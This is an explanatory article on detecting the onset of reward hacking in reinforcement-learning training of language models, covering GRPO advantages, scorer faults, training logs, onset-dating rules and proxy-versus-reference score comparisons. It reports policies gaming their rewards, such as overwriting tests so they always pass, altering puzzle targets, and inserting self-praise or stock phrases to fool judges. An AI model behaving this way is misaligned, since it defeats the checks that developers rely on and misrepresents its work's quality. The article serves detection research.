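# Detecting the onset of reward hacking from reward divergence and training logs

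## Reward hacking and what a training log records

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to improve them at mathematics, programming, following instructions or answering medical questions. Developers want correct programs and useful answers, but the algorithm optimises a proxy for these, such as the share of tests a program passes or the mark an automatic grader gives. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score higher on the proxy without doing the intended task any better.

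An early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

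Anyone who watched the boat could see what had gone wrong, but a language model's training run produces far more to check. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) logged 325 runs in which small models trained on coding problems, and collected more than 19.3 million answers, close to 60,000 per run. That is too many for anyone to read, so finding out whether a run went wrong, and at which step, requires statistics and automated searches of the files the run saved.

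### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. It answers prompts with some randomness, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Each answer it produces during training is called a rollout. A training run repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times: produce rollouts, score them, and update the policy.

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each step starts with a batch of prompts. For every prompt the policy writes a group of answers: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, eight by default in TRL, an open-source training library whose manual for the algorithm is Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. The scorer gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares the answer with the rest of its group:

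advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt eight times. Seven answers are middling and score 0.5. The eighth is no better, but it ends with a claim that it has met every requirement, and the scorer gives it 1.0. The group mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so the eighth answer has an advantage of 0.4375 / 0.165, or about 2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives 2.47 and −0.35.) The update makes the policy more likely to end answers with this claim,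 which is a shortcut, meaning a behaviour that earns reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure.

The size of the bonus hardly matters. If the ending had earned 0.6 instead of 1.0, its advantage would still have been 2.65, because dividing by the group's spread rescales the rewards. A slight bias in the scorer can thus dominate an update when nothing else separates the answers. The advantages also change as more answers use the shortcut. With four shortcut answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 for those answers and −1 for the others. With seven out of eight, the one answer without the shortcut has an advantage of −2.65, so training makes it less likely. Once all eight use the shortcut, the spread is zero and the prompt no longer provides a training signal.

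In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, Gupta and Joshi (2026) state that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers. They add that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning because the policy cannot learn to trigger them, but it can learn to trigger errors that depend on a keyword or a format. In one controlled experiment they cite, a scorer that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean scorer.

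### Where the reward comes from

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. For language models, it usually comes from program tests, a learned reward model or a judge.

Program tests run the model's code and check the result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to study how this fails. One file contains an arithmetic puzzle (combine these numbers to reach a target), another contains the test, and the model can edit both. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model first trained to imitate another model's solutions, learned to overwrite the test so that it always passed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach.

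A learned reward model is a second network that developers train, typically on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict which answer people would prefer. Such networks tend to favour longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe how policies exploit this by writing more. When the researchers scaled down the reward for answers that were long relative to others in their group, the answers became much shorter and performance stayed comparable, which suggests that much of the extra text had not improved quality.

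For open-ended tasks, developers often score answers with a judge, a language model that applies a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that policies trained on medical and scientific tasks came to exploit weak judges in a few recurring ways. For example, the judges gave credit for a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, or treated something implied as if it were stated. Stronger judges reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

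These scorers make different kinds of errors. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule that matched final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers. A policy can exploit wrong acceptances, so a run scored by a judge generally needs closer watching than one scored by matching answers against a key.

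### Why the reward curve is not enough

Definitions of reward hacking differ in what they apply to. Khalifa and colleagues apply the term to a single rollout: one that passes the tests (proxy reward 1) and fails the original puzzle (true reward 0). Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a trend over a run. They write a judge's score as a sum,

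score = true quality + bias + noise,

and speak of hacking when the bias term grows on average over training while true quality stays flat or falls. The two can disagree. A run in which a few answers cheat while the average answer still improves contains hacking in the first sense and none in the second, which is one reason why the onset, the step at which hacking counts as having begun, needs a stated rule. Neither definition requires intent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds a practical warning: tampering with tests, exploiting a learned reward and neglecting unmeasured quality are distinct mechanisms, and nobody should pool them into one rate.

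In principle, almost any proxy reward can be hacked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a pair of reward functions as unhackable if no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training. The theorem does not establish whether hacking will occur in a particular training run, and in many runs it does not.

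Nobody can identify hacking from the proxy reward alone, because the log records only the total of the sum in Wang and colleagues' definition, not its parts. If the total rises by a tenth, better answers may account for all of the rise or none of it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the same proxy reward. Two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic, but the reward curve shows more passed tests in both cases. In a run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the training reward rose even as the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The reward in that run came from agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers. Telling these cases apart requires a reference score, which is a measure of quality that training never optimises, or some other trace in the log.

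### What the log holds

Training software keeps records of steps, rollouts and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. Which records are available depends on settings chosen before anyone suspected hacking. The defaults below are TRL's.

| Record | Level | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward and its spread | Step | Every 10 steps |
| Mean, shortest and longest answer | Step | Every 10 steps |
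| Entropy | Step | Every 10 steps |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Step | Only if training penalises it |
| Prompts and answers | Rollout | Off |
| Copy of the policy | Checkpoint | Every 500 steps |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. At each position it equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token, and the log gives the average over all positions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Entropy is low where the policy almost always produces the same stock phrase, but also where it almost always produces the right answer.

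KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model that training started with. It is the average of ln(p now / p at the start) over text that the current policy writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.69 per token if the policy now gives each token it writes twice its original probability. DeepSeekMath's objective includes a penalty on this divergence. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), such a penalty restrains reward hacking considerably but also holds back legitimate learning. TRL leaves the penalty off by default, and does not log the divergence when the penalty is off.

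A useful log records at least four fields for each rollout: the step, the prompt, the output and the score. Wang and colleagues used these fields and the rubric. One published example, *PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, has a file for each training step and a line for each rollout, with its prompt, response and reward. Many runs record less. The software described in Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* writes a line of numbers for every rollout, but by default it saves full transcripts for only four groups per step. With eight rollouts per group, that is 32 transcripts per step. If each rollout independently had a 1% chance of using a shortcut, about one step in four would have a saved transcript that shows it.

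Sparse checkpoints can also leave no intermediate version of the model from before hacking began. Wang and colleagues deliberately built biases into a judge and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against it. In the six runs where hacking took hold, they placed the onset between step 68 and step 478. If checkpoints had been saved every 500 steps, those runs could only have returned to the starting model to get a version from before the onset.

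### Forecasting, raising an alarm, and dating the onset afterwards

"Detecting the onset" can mean three different jobs, which draw on different information and serve different decisions.

Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of reward hacking before a run starts. They take sample answers from the untrained policy and logs from a few runs that used less compute, and simulate when at least half of the rollouts would be hacks. The forecast is a range of likely steps, because repeated runs with the same settings reach that point at different times. A developer can use it to choose the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. By screening different orders of the same problems, Deng and colleagues found some that let the policy train for 96.6% longer without hacking. But a developer cannot use the forecast to determine what a particular run is doing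 at step 200.

An alarm has to detect the onset of hacking during the run, using only the log up to the present step. A jump over the last twenty steps may be the start of hacking or a chance fluctuation, and the later steps that would show which have not happened yet. A false alarm interrupts a healthy run, while a long detection delay (the number of steps between onset and alarm) gives the hacking time to spread and wastes computing power. After an alarm, developers must decide whether to pause or stop the run, change its settings, or repair the scorer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a diagnostic for detecting hacking during training and lists early stopping and tuning settings as its uses.

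Locating the onset after a run is easier in one respect, because the whole log is available. Wang and colleagues' log-analysis agent, a language model with tools for searching saved rollouts, compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrows down the step at which it took hold. Its accuracy at this task is weak evidence of how well it would work as an alarm during training, when there are no late answers to compare. The step it identifies helps a team decide which checkpoint to keep and what to change in the reward before the next run. It also matters to anyone reusing the rollouts as training data. Khalifa and colleagues trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two Qwen models that had not hacked before hacked in 80 to 90% of rollouts at the peak.

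All three tasks depend on deciding whether a single rollout is a hack. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six language models at making that decision. A run's hack rate, the share of rollouts at a step that use a shortcut, is calculated from these decisions. A detector that misses a shortcut therefore makes hacking appear to start later, and one that flags legitimate answers can make it appear to start earlier.

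## Deciding which training step counts as the onset

Measuring a detector's delay, or comparing two detectors, requires agreement on the step at which hacking began. An alarm at step 200 is 50 steps late if hacking began at step 150, but it is either false or a useful early warning if hacking began at step 250. The log of an ordinary training run does not show when hacking began, because it does not separate true quality from the judge's biases.

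Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building a judge with a fault they had chosen. Their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), logs the quality score separately from the reward that comes from the fault, and a fixed rule uses both to decide which training step counts as the onset.

### A judge with a planted bias

In CHERRL two judges, both running the model Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. The clean judge scores it against the rubric. The biased judge only checks whether the answer has one chosen feature. The policy trains on the sum:

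proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the biased judge finds the feature and 0 if it does not. The clean score serves as the reference score, but with a reservation: it is also part of the reward, so training optimises it too. If the policy learned to exploit a weakness of the clean judge, both scores would rise together and the comparison would miss it. As a check on the clean judge, two of the paper's authors graded answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics. Their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

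Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases, one per run. They used each bias twice, once on VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and once on HealthBench (medical questions). The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" in one run and a closing "feel free" in another. The tone bias rewarded warm or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias rewarded claims that the answer met the user's needs, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. Reward hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. In the other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy reward stayed close to the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely there for the bonus to reinforce them in time.

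### From two signals to one step

The first signal is the reward gap, averaged over the N answers at step t:

G(t) = (1/N) Σ (proxy reward − clean score)

In CHERRL, the two scores differ only by the bonus, so the gap G(t) is 0.5 times the hack rate, which is the share of answers that earned the bonus. If 20 of 100 answers show the bias, the bonuses add up to 10 and G(t) is 0.10. The gap reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every answer shows the bias. The clean judge's mistakes cancel out because they affect both scores equally. A gap between two independent scorers would also include their ordinary disagreements.

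The second signal, shortcut prevalence or M(t), is the percentage of top-scoring answers (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. Shortcuts are identified by matching fixed text patterns, not by the biased judge. An answer needs a nearly perfect clean score to qualify without the bonus but only 0.49 with it, so M(t) tends to be higher than the share of shortcuts among all answers. M(t) has no value at steps with fewer than 20 top-scoring answers.

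The rule then has four parts:

1. Average each signal over five steps: the step itself, the two before it and the two after it.
2. Combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which makes 12 pairs.
3. For each pair, find the first step at which both smoothed signals reach their thresholds.
4. Take the most frequent of the 12 results as the reference onset, or the earlier step in a tie. The earliest and latest results form an interval around it.

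The gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus. The smoothing at each step uses the two steps after it, which is harmless when dating the onset in a finished run but would delay an alarm by two steps.

| Run | Reference onset | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
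| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

In four runs, the choice of thresholds changes the onset by at most 14 steps. The other two runs have wide intervals, for different reasons. In the VerInstruct lexical run, the rewarded words already occurred in ordinary answers before the policy began to rely on them. In the format run, the three-part structure spread slowly. A detector that fires at step 440 in the format run is 139 steps late when measured against the reference onset, but on time when measured against the interval. Wang and colleagues report errors against both. In five of the six runs, the reference onset is also the first step of the interval, so it marks an early point in the transition.

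Five of the authors also tested whether people can see the shortcuts. They labelled 120 answers from four of the runs, with ten from before the onset, ten from around it and ten from after it in each run. They saw the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the training step or the reward, and marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. All five chose the same label for 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each answer. Only one of the other 35 answers was marked both "absent" and "dominant". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.897.

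Prepared readers can thus recognise these shortcuts consistently. The audit is weaker evidence for the onset dates, because its published figures measure agreement between annotators, not whether the labels change at the reference onset. The annotators also wrote the paper, and the sample left out the two runs with the earliest onsets.

The rule also omits half of the paper's definition of hacking, because neither G(t) nor M(t) shows whether true quality has stopped rising. If medical answers improved steadily during a run while more and more of them ended with "feel free to ask", the rule would record an onset once about a fifth of the answers ended that way, even though no hacking had occurred under the definition. In the six hacked runs, the clean score leveled off or declined, so the omission probably matters little there. Anyone who applies the rule to a new run should check the clean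 score separately.

### How far other rules would move the date

Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that threshold, they record its last step as the onset, so a run with no hacking gets the same onset as one that first reaches the threshold at its last step. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use a lower hack rate of 25% but require it at two consecutive evaluations, so a single chance spike doesn't count. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, count a policy as hacking when hacks outnumber correct answers or when the share of correct answers falls below half its level before training.

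In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define the onset by a rise from the starting level instead of a fixed level. For each kind of shortcut, they measure the share of answers that use it, are wrong, and still pass the judge. The onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which this share is at least five percentage points above its value at step 0. Subtracting the starting value matters when a shortcut is common before training. In an extreme case from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small model earned a hidden reward for using the word "whisper" in stories about an ancient forest. The word already appeared in 83.59% of the stories before training, so that run was past the 50% mark at step 0.

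An invented run with an evaluation every 20 steps shows how much the choice matters:

| Step | Hacks (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40 |
| 80 | 5 | 51 |
| 100 | 8 | 52 |
| 120 | 12 | 51 |
| 140 | 17 | 48 |
| 160 | 22 | 45 |
| 180 | 28 | 41 |
| 200 | 36 | 37 |
| 220 | 45 | 30 |
| 240 | 55 | 24 |

The five rules give these dates:

| Rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| Five points above the start, twice in a row (Lyu and colleagues) | 100 |
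| CHERRL's 12 threshold pairs (Wang and colleagues) | 140 (interval 140–180) |
| At least 25%, twice in a row (Beigi and colleagues) | 180 |
| More hacks than correct answers (Wong and colleagues) | 220 |
| At least half of rollouts (Deng and colleagues) | 240 |

CHERRL's onset is dated to step 140, assuming that every hack earns a 0.5 bonus, that the shortcut appears in at least 30% of top-scoring answers by that step, and that no smoothing is applied. Under these assumptions, the onset step depends only on the gap thresholds. Four pairs of thresholds give step 140, four give 160 and four give 180, and the earliest is used to break the tie.

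The onset dates span 140 steps, so the same alarm at step 190 in the same run would be 90 steps late under the earliest date and 50 steps early under the latest. The share of correct answers peaks at step 100, so dating the onset from falling quality would agree with the earliest date.

A similar split appears in a real run, in which Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests and held back a complete set. The score on the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then collapsed, but the hack rate did not reach a sustained 25% until about step 164. Part of the difference comes from how they label rollouts. An answer counts as a hack only if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Between those two steps, the policy wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests and only some of the complete ones, which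 do not count as hacks.

Labels also differ in whether a hack requires a wrong solution. Khalifa and colleagues' definition requires one. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the policy can write the test function that checks its own program, and a rollout with a rigged test function counts as a hack even if the program is correct. Two teams using these different definitions could therefore apply the same 50% rule to the same rollouts and choose different onset steps.

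The choice of threshold can also determine whether a run counts as having an onset. Across 24 runs, Lyu and colleagues found nine onsets with their main rule and 12 when a rise of 2.5 points at a single evaluation was enough to count. The extra onsets under the looser rules were brief rises of 5 to 13 answers out of 200, which may be early exploitation that died out or only noise.

The choice of rule matters less when hacking spreads fast. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a planted word typically went from almost no answers to about half of them within roughly 20 steps, so any threshold between those levels gives nearly the same onset step. For a slow run like the VerInstruct format run, a single onset step leaves out most of what happened. A low threshold above the starting rate is safer for choosing a checkpoint to return to, because the saved model will contain less hacking. The 50% rule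 measures how long a run can continue before hacking dominates it. Anyone who publishes a detection delay should state the rule and preferably publish the hack-rate curve, so that others can recalculate the delay with their own rule.

### Why some shortcuts take hold earlier

The CHERRL onsets are spread over more than 400 steps, although the policy, the training algorithm and the size of the bonus were the same. Wang and colleagues propose that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut already tends to occur in good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

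odds ratio = odds of the shortcut among successful answers / odds of the shortcut among unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose that 10 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, so the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. If 17 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, their odds are 17 to 83, or 0.20, and the odds ratio is about 0.54. A ratio below 1 means that the shortcut, here self-praise, is more common among unsuccessful answers, and a ratio above 1 means that it is more common among successful ones.

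The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets. The ratio was 0.86 for the format run, 0.91 for HealthBench lexical, 1.02 for HealthBench tone and 1.09 for VerInstruct lexical. The proposed explanation is that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever else those answers contain. A shortcut that accompanies good answers can therefore spread even without its bonus, while one that accompanies bad answers can spread only through the bonus.

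Six runs are weak evidence for this. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation comes from the self-praise runs; among the other four runs it is −0.4. Each setting also had only one run, and onsets vary by chance. When Deng and colleagues repeated training recipes ten times, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 23.5% on average. The gap between steps 68 and 91 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between steps 116 and 460 is much harder to explain that way.

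Another problem is that the ratio over the 60-step window may already reflect some of the growth it is meant to explain, because the bonus was active from the start and the window closes only eight steps before the earliest onset. Wang and colleagues also report the ratio over the first 30 steps for two of the runs. It is 1.01 for the format run and 0.78 for the HealthBench lexical run, yet the lexical shortcut took hold 210 steps earlier, so this pair contradicts the hypothesis on the shorter window.

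#### The size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated the same two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0:

| Run | Bonus | Reference onset | Odds ratio, 60 steps | Step at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 139 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 93 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 80 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 171 |
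| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 171 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 169 |

They conclude that shortcuts with lower odds ratios take longer to find at every bonus size, but their results support this only at a bonus of 0.5. At bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format shortcut has the higher odds ratio but also the later onset.

The lexical onset came earlier when the bonus was larger. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which cancels the size of the bonus only if nothing else makes the rewards differ. Here the clean scores also varied, and a bonus of 1.0 outweighs those differences more often than a bonus of 0.3.

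The format run is less clear, because part of the shift in its reference onset could come from the rule. A fixed gap threshold is easier to reach when the bonus is large: a gap of 0.10 means that a third of answers earned a 0.3 bonus, but only a tenth earned a 1.0 bonus. The step at which the shortcut reached 20% prevalence does not depend on the gap, and it hardly moved in the format run. At the standard bonus, that step also came 130 steps before the reference onset, which is another sign that a single onset step describes a gradual change only loosely.

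#### How hard the pattern is to produce

Some patterns are harder for a small model to write. Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern 300 times. It succeeded in every attempt for the lexical pattern, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They use these differences to explain how fast hacking grows after the onset, not when the onset comes. The format shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at every bonus size, while in the five other hacked runs the incidence of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The self-praise pattern took hold late even though it was easy to write.

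#### How often the policy tries the shortcut

An odds ratio contains no information about frequency. A shortcut in 1% of answers and another in 30% can have the same ratio, but the policy has far more chances to earn a reward with the second. Prime Intellect's forest stories, written by a model with one billion parameters, show how much this can matter:

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories have it |
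|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100. A rare shortcut can therefore be slow to appear and still take over.

Lyu and colleagues combine frequency with the judge's errors in a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of answers per step that use a shortcut and get rewarded for it:

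exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the shortcut × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run with 256 answers per step, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers merely asserted that an advanced algorithm had found the answer correct, and the judge accepted 61% of these. This shortcut's exposure was therefore about 3.3 accepted answers per step (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61). The judge accepted another shortcut 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The first shortcut was the one that took hold, at step 60.

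Across 14 onsets, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure (rank correlation −0.84), so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. This is probably because a shortcut needs a few hundred rewarded uses before its use rises sharply. In these runs, the number was between 234 and 804. But the researchers had to raise the shortcuts' frequencies artificially by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included them, because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the 14 shortcuts they studied.

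CHERRL's biased judge adds the bonus whenever it detects the feature, so exposure depends mainly on how often the policy produces that feature. This fits the suspicion that the two failed shortcuts were too rare, but leaves open whether the odds ratio explains anything beyond frequency. Frequency is not a sufficient explanation either, because Deng and colleagues found some policies that hacked more often before training but took longer to reach the 50% mark.

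#### What else the policy can earn

The onset also depends on how much reward honest answers earn. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the same judges on hard and on easy mathematics problems. In seven of 12 matched pairs, a shortcut took hold only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which may explain the difference. On hard problems, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted hack stood out from its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the judge accepted almost two thirds, and the same hack received an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

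However, very easy tasks do not protect a run from early hacking. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a visible writing task and varied how the task was scored. When an answer had to pass all nine checks, which the model almost never managed, half of the answers contained the word by step 38. When only the easiest check counted, the model had a perfect task score from the start, and hacking reached the same level at step 47. When the score was the average of seven checks, which the model could improve gradually, hacking reached that level at step 77. Honest reward seems to delay hacking when the model can still gain more of it.

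Wong and colleagues likewise found that hacking started about 70 steps later when the model could initially solve 49% of the coding problems than when it could solve 20%. Their rule may account for some of that delay. It requires hacks to outnumber correct answers, so a model that solves more problems has to hack more often to meet it.

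## Comparing the training reward with a held-out score

Unless the scorer's faults were planted, as in the CHERRL experiment, nobody knows where they are. Developers can instead periodically compare the proxy reward with a reference score from a second, better scorer. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy.

### A score that rises and then falls

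Researchers had often noticed this pattern before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model during training.

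The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α governs how fast the gold score improves early on, and β governs how strongly further training erodes the gain. At the peak the slope is zero, so α − β ln d − β = 0, which gives

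d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

and a gain there of β times that distance.

With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to 0.67 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 12.2. At that point the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score may be at its highest yet.

The curve is flat near its peak, which makes the fall hard to detect early. Whatever the values of α and β, a policy loses only 2% of its gain by moving 20% beyond the peak distance, 11% by moving 50% beyond it, and 39% by reaching twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the step number, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On this curve, a run that peaked at step 200 would have lost 2% of its gain by step 240 and 11% by step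 300.

The formula cannot forecast the peak of a new run, because fitting α and β requires gold scores, but it does help to compare setups. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and so a later and higher peak. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

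The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments also did not settle how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

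### Setting up the comparison

Two groups ran this kind of check on rubric-based training in 2026: Mahmoud and colleagues, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. Their procedures differ in detail but share the same steps:

1. Before training, set aside a fixed set of prompts that the policy will never train on.
2. Choose a reference that is independent of the training judge, such as a stronger model from another developer.
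3. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the current policy answer all of these prompts, and save the answers.
4. Grade the same answers with both the training judge and the reference, using the same rubrics.
5. Plot both scores and look for a falling reference under a rising proxy.

The proxy reward and the reference score need to be computed on the same answers. If the proxy reward came from the training prompts and the reference score from held-out ones, a gap could open simply because the policy had memorised material from the training prompts. When the answers, rubrics and weights are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the judges. However, neither score measures what the rubric leaves out, so even strong judges can prefer worse answers.

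The prompt sets do not need to be large. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts in each domain. Yang and colleagues used separate benchmarks, with 1,000 medical prompts from the hard part of HealthBench and 368 science prompts from ResearchQA. Separate benchmarks also test whether the policy's gains carry over to unfamiliar rubrics.

The reference judge is used for periodic checks instead of training because it costs more. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Suppose a run produces 1,024 rollouts per step, so the training judge grades 20,480 answers in 20 steps. Having the reference judge grade 1,000 held-out answers once every 20 steps costs as much as 20,000 more gradings by the training judge, which roughly doubles the bill. Grading 300 held-out answers raises the bill by about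 30%, while using the reference judge for every rollout would multiply it by 20.

### Why direction matters more than distance

A reference judge has its own biases, and no one knows how far apart two judges' scores should be without reward hacking. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only how the two scores move, not the size of the gap between them. Suppose the reference judge marks every set of answers 10 points too low. If true quality falls from 41% to 38%, the judge's score falls from 31% to 28%, which is still a 3-point fall. Likewise, a training judge that is always 20 points too generous widens the gap by the same amount at every checkpoint, so a fixed offset in either judge doesn't affect whether its score rises or falls.

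An offset that changes during training can do both. If the reference judge gives long answers lower scores and the policy learns to write longer ones, the reference score will fall even if the content is as good as before. The comparison alone cannot rule this out, so a falling reference score is a reason to read the answers.

A gap that widens while both scores rise is weaker evidence of hacking. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, then for every point that selection adds to the proxy, expected quality rises by

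variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, a gain of 10 points on the proxy brings 5 points of real improvement, so the gap widens by 5 points even though the answers are getting better. Under these assumptions, selecting harder on the proxy never lowers quality, so any fall in quality must have another cause. The most likely cause in their experiments was that the policy had moved towards answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range of the training examples but worse beyond it.

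In an intermediate case, the reference score stops rising while the proxy keeps rising. Gupta and Joshi call this a plateau and reserve "divergence" for a falling reference score. Both can count as hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires only that true quality does not improve while the bias grows. A plateau is harder to interpret than a fall, because the policy may have learned all it can from these prompts or may be improving in ways the reference does not measure.

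### Two judges on medical and science questions

In the main medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, which used Qwen3-8B, the proxy and reference scores rose together until about step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the reference score had fallen while the proxy had climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points.

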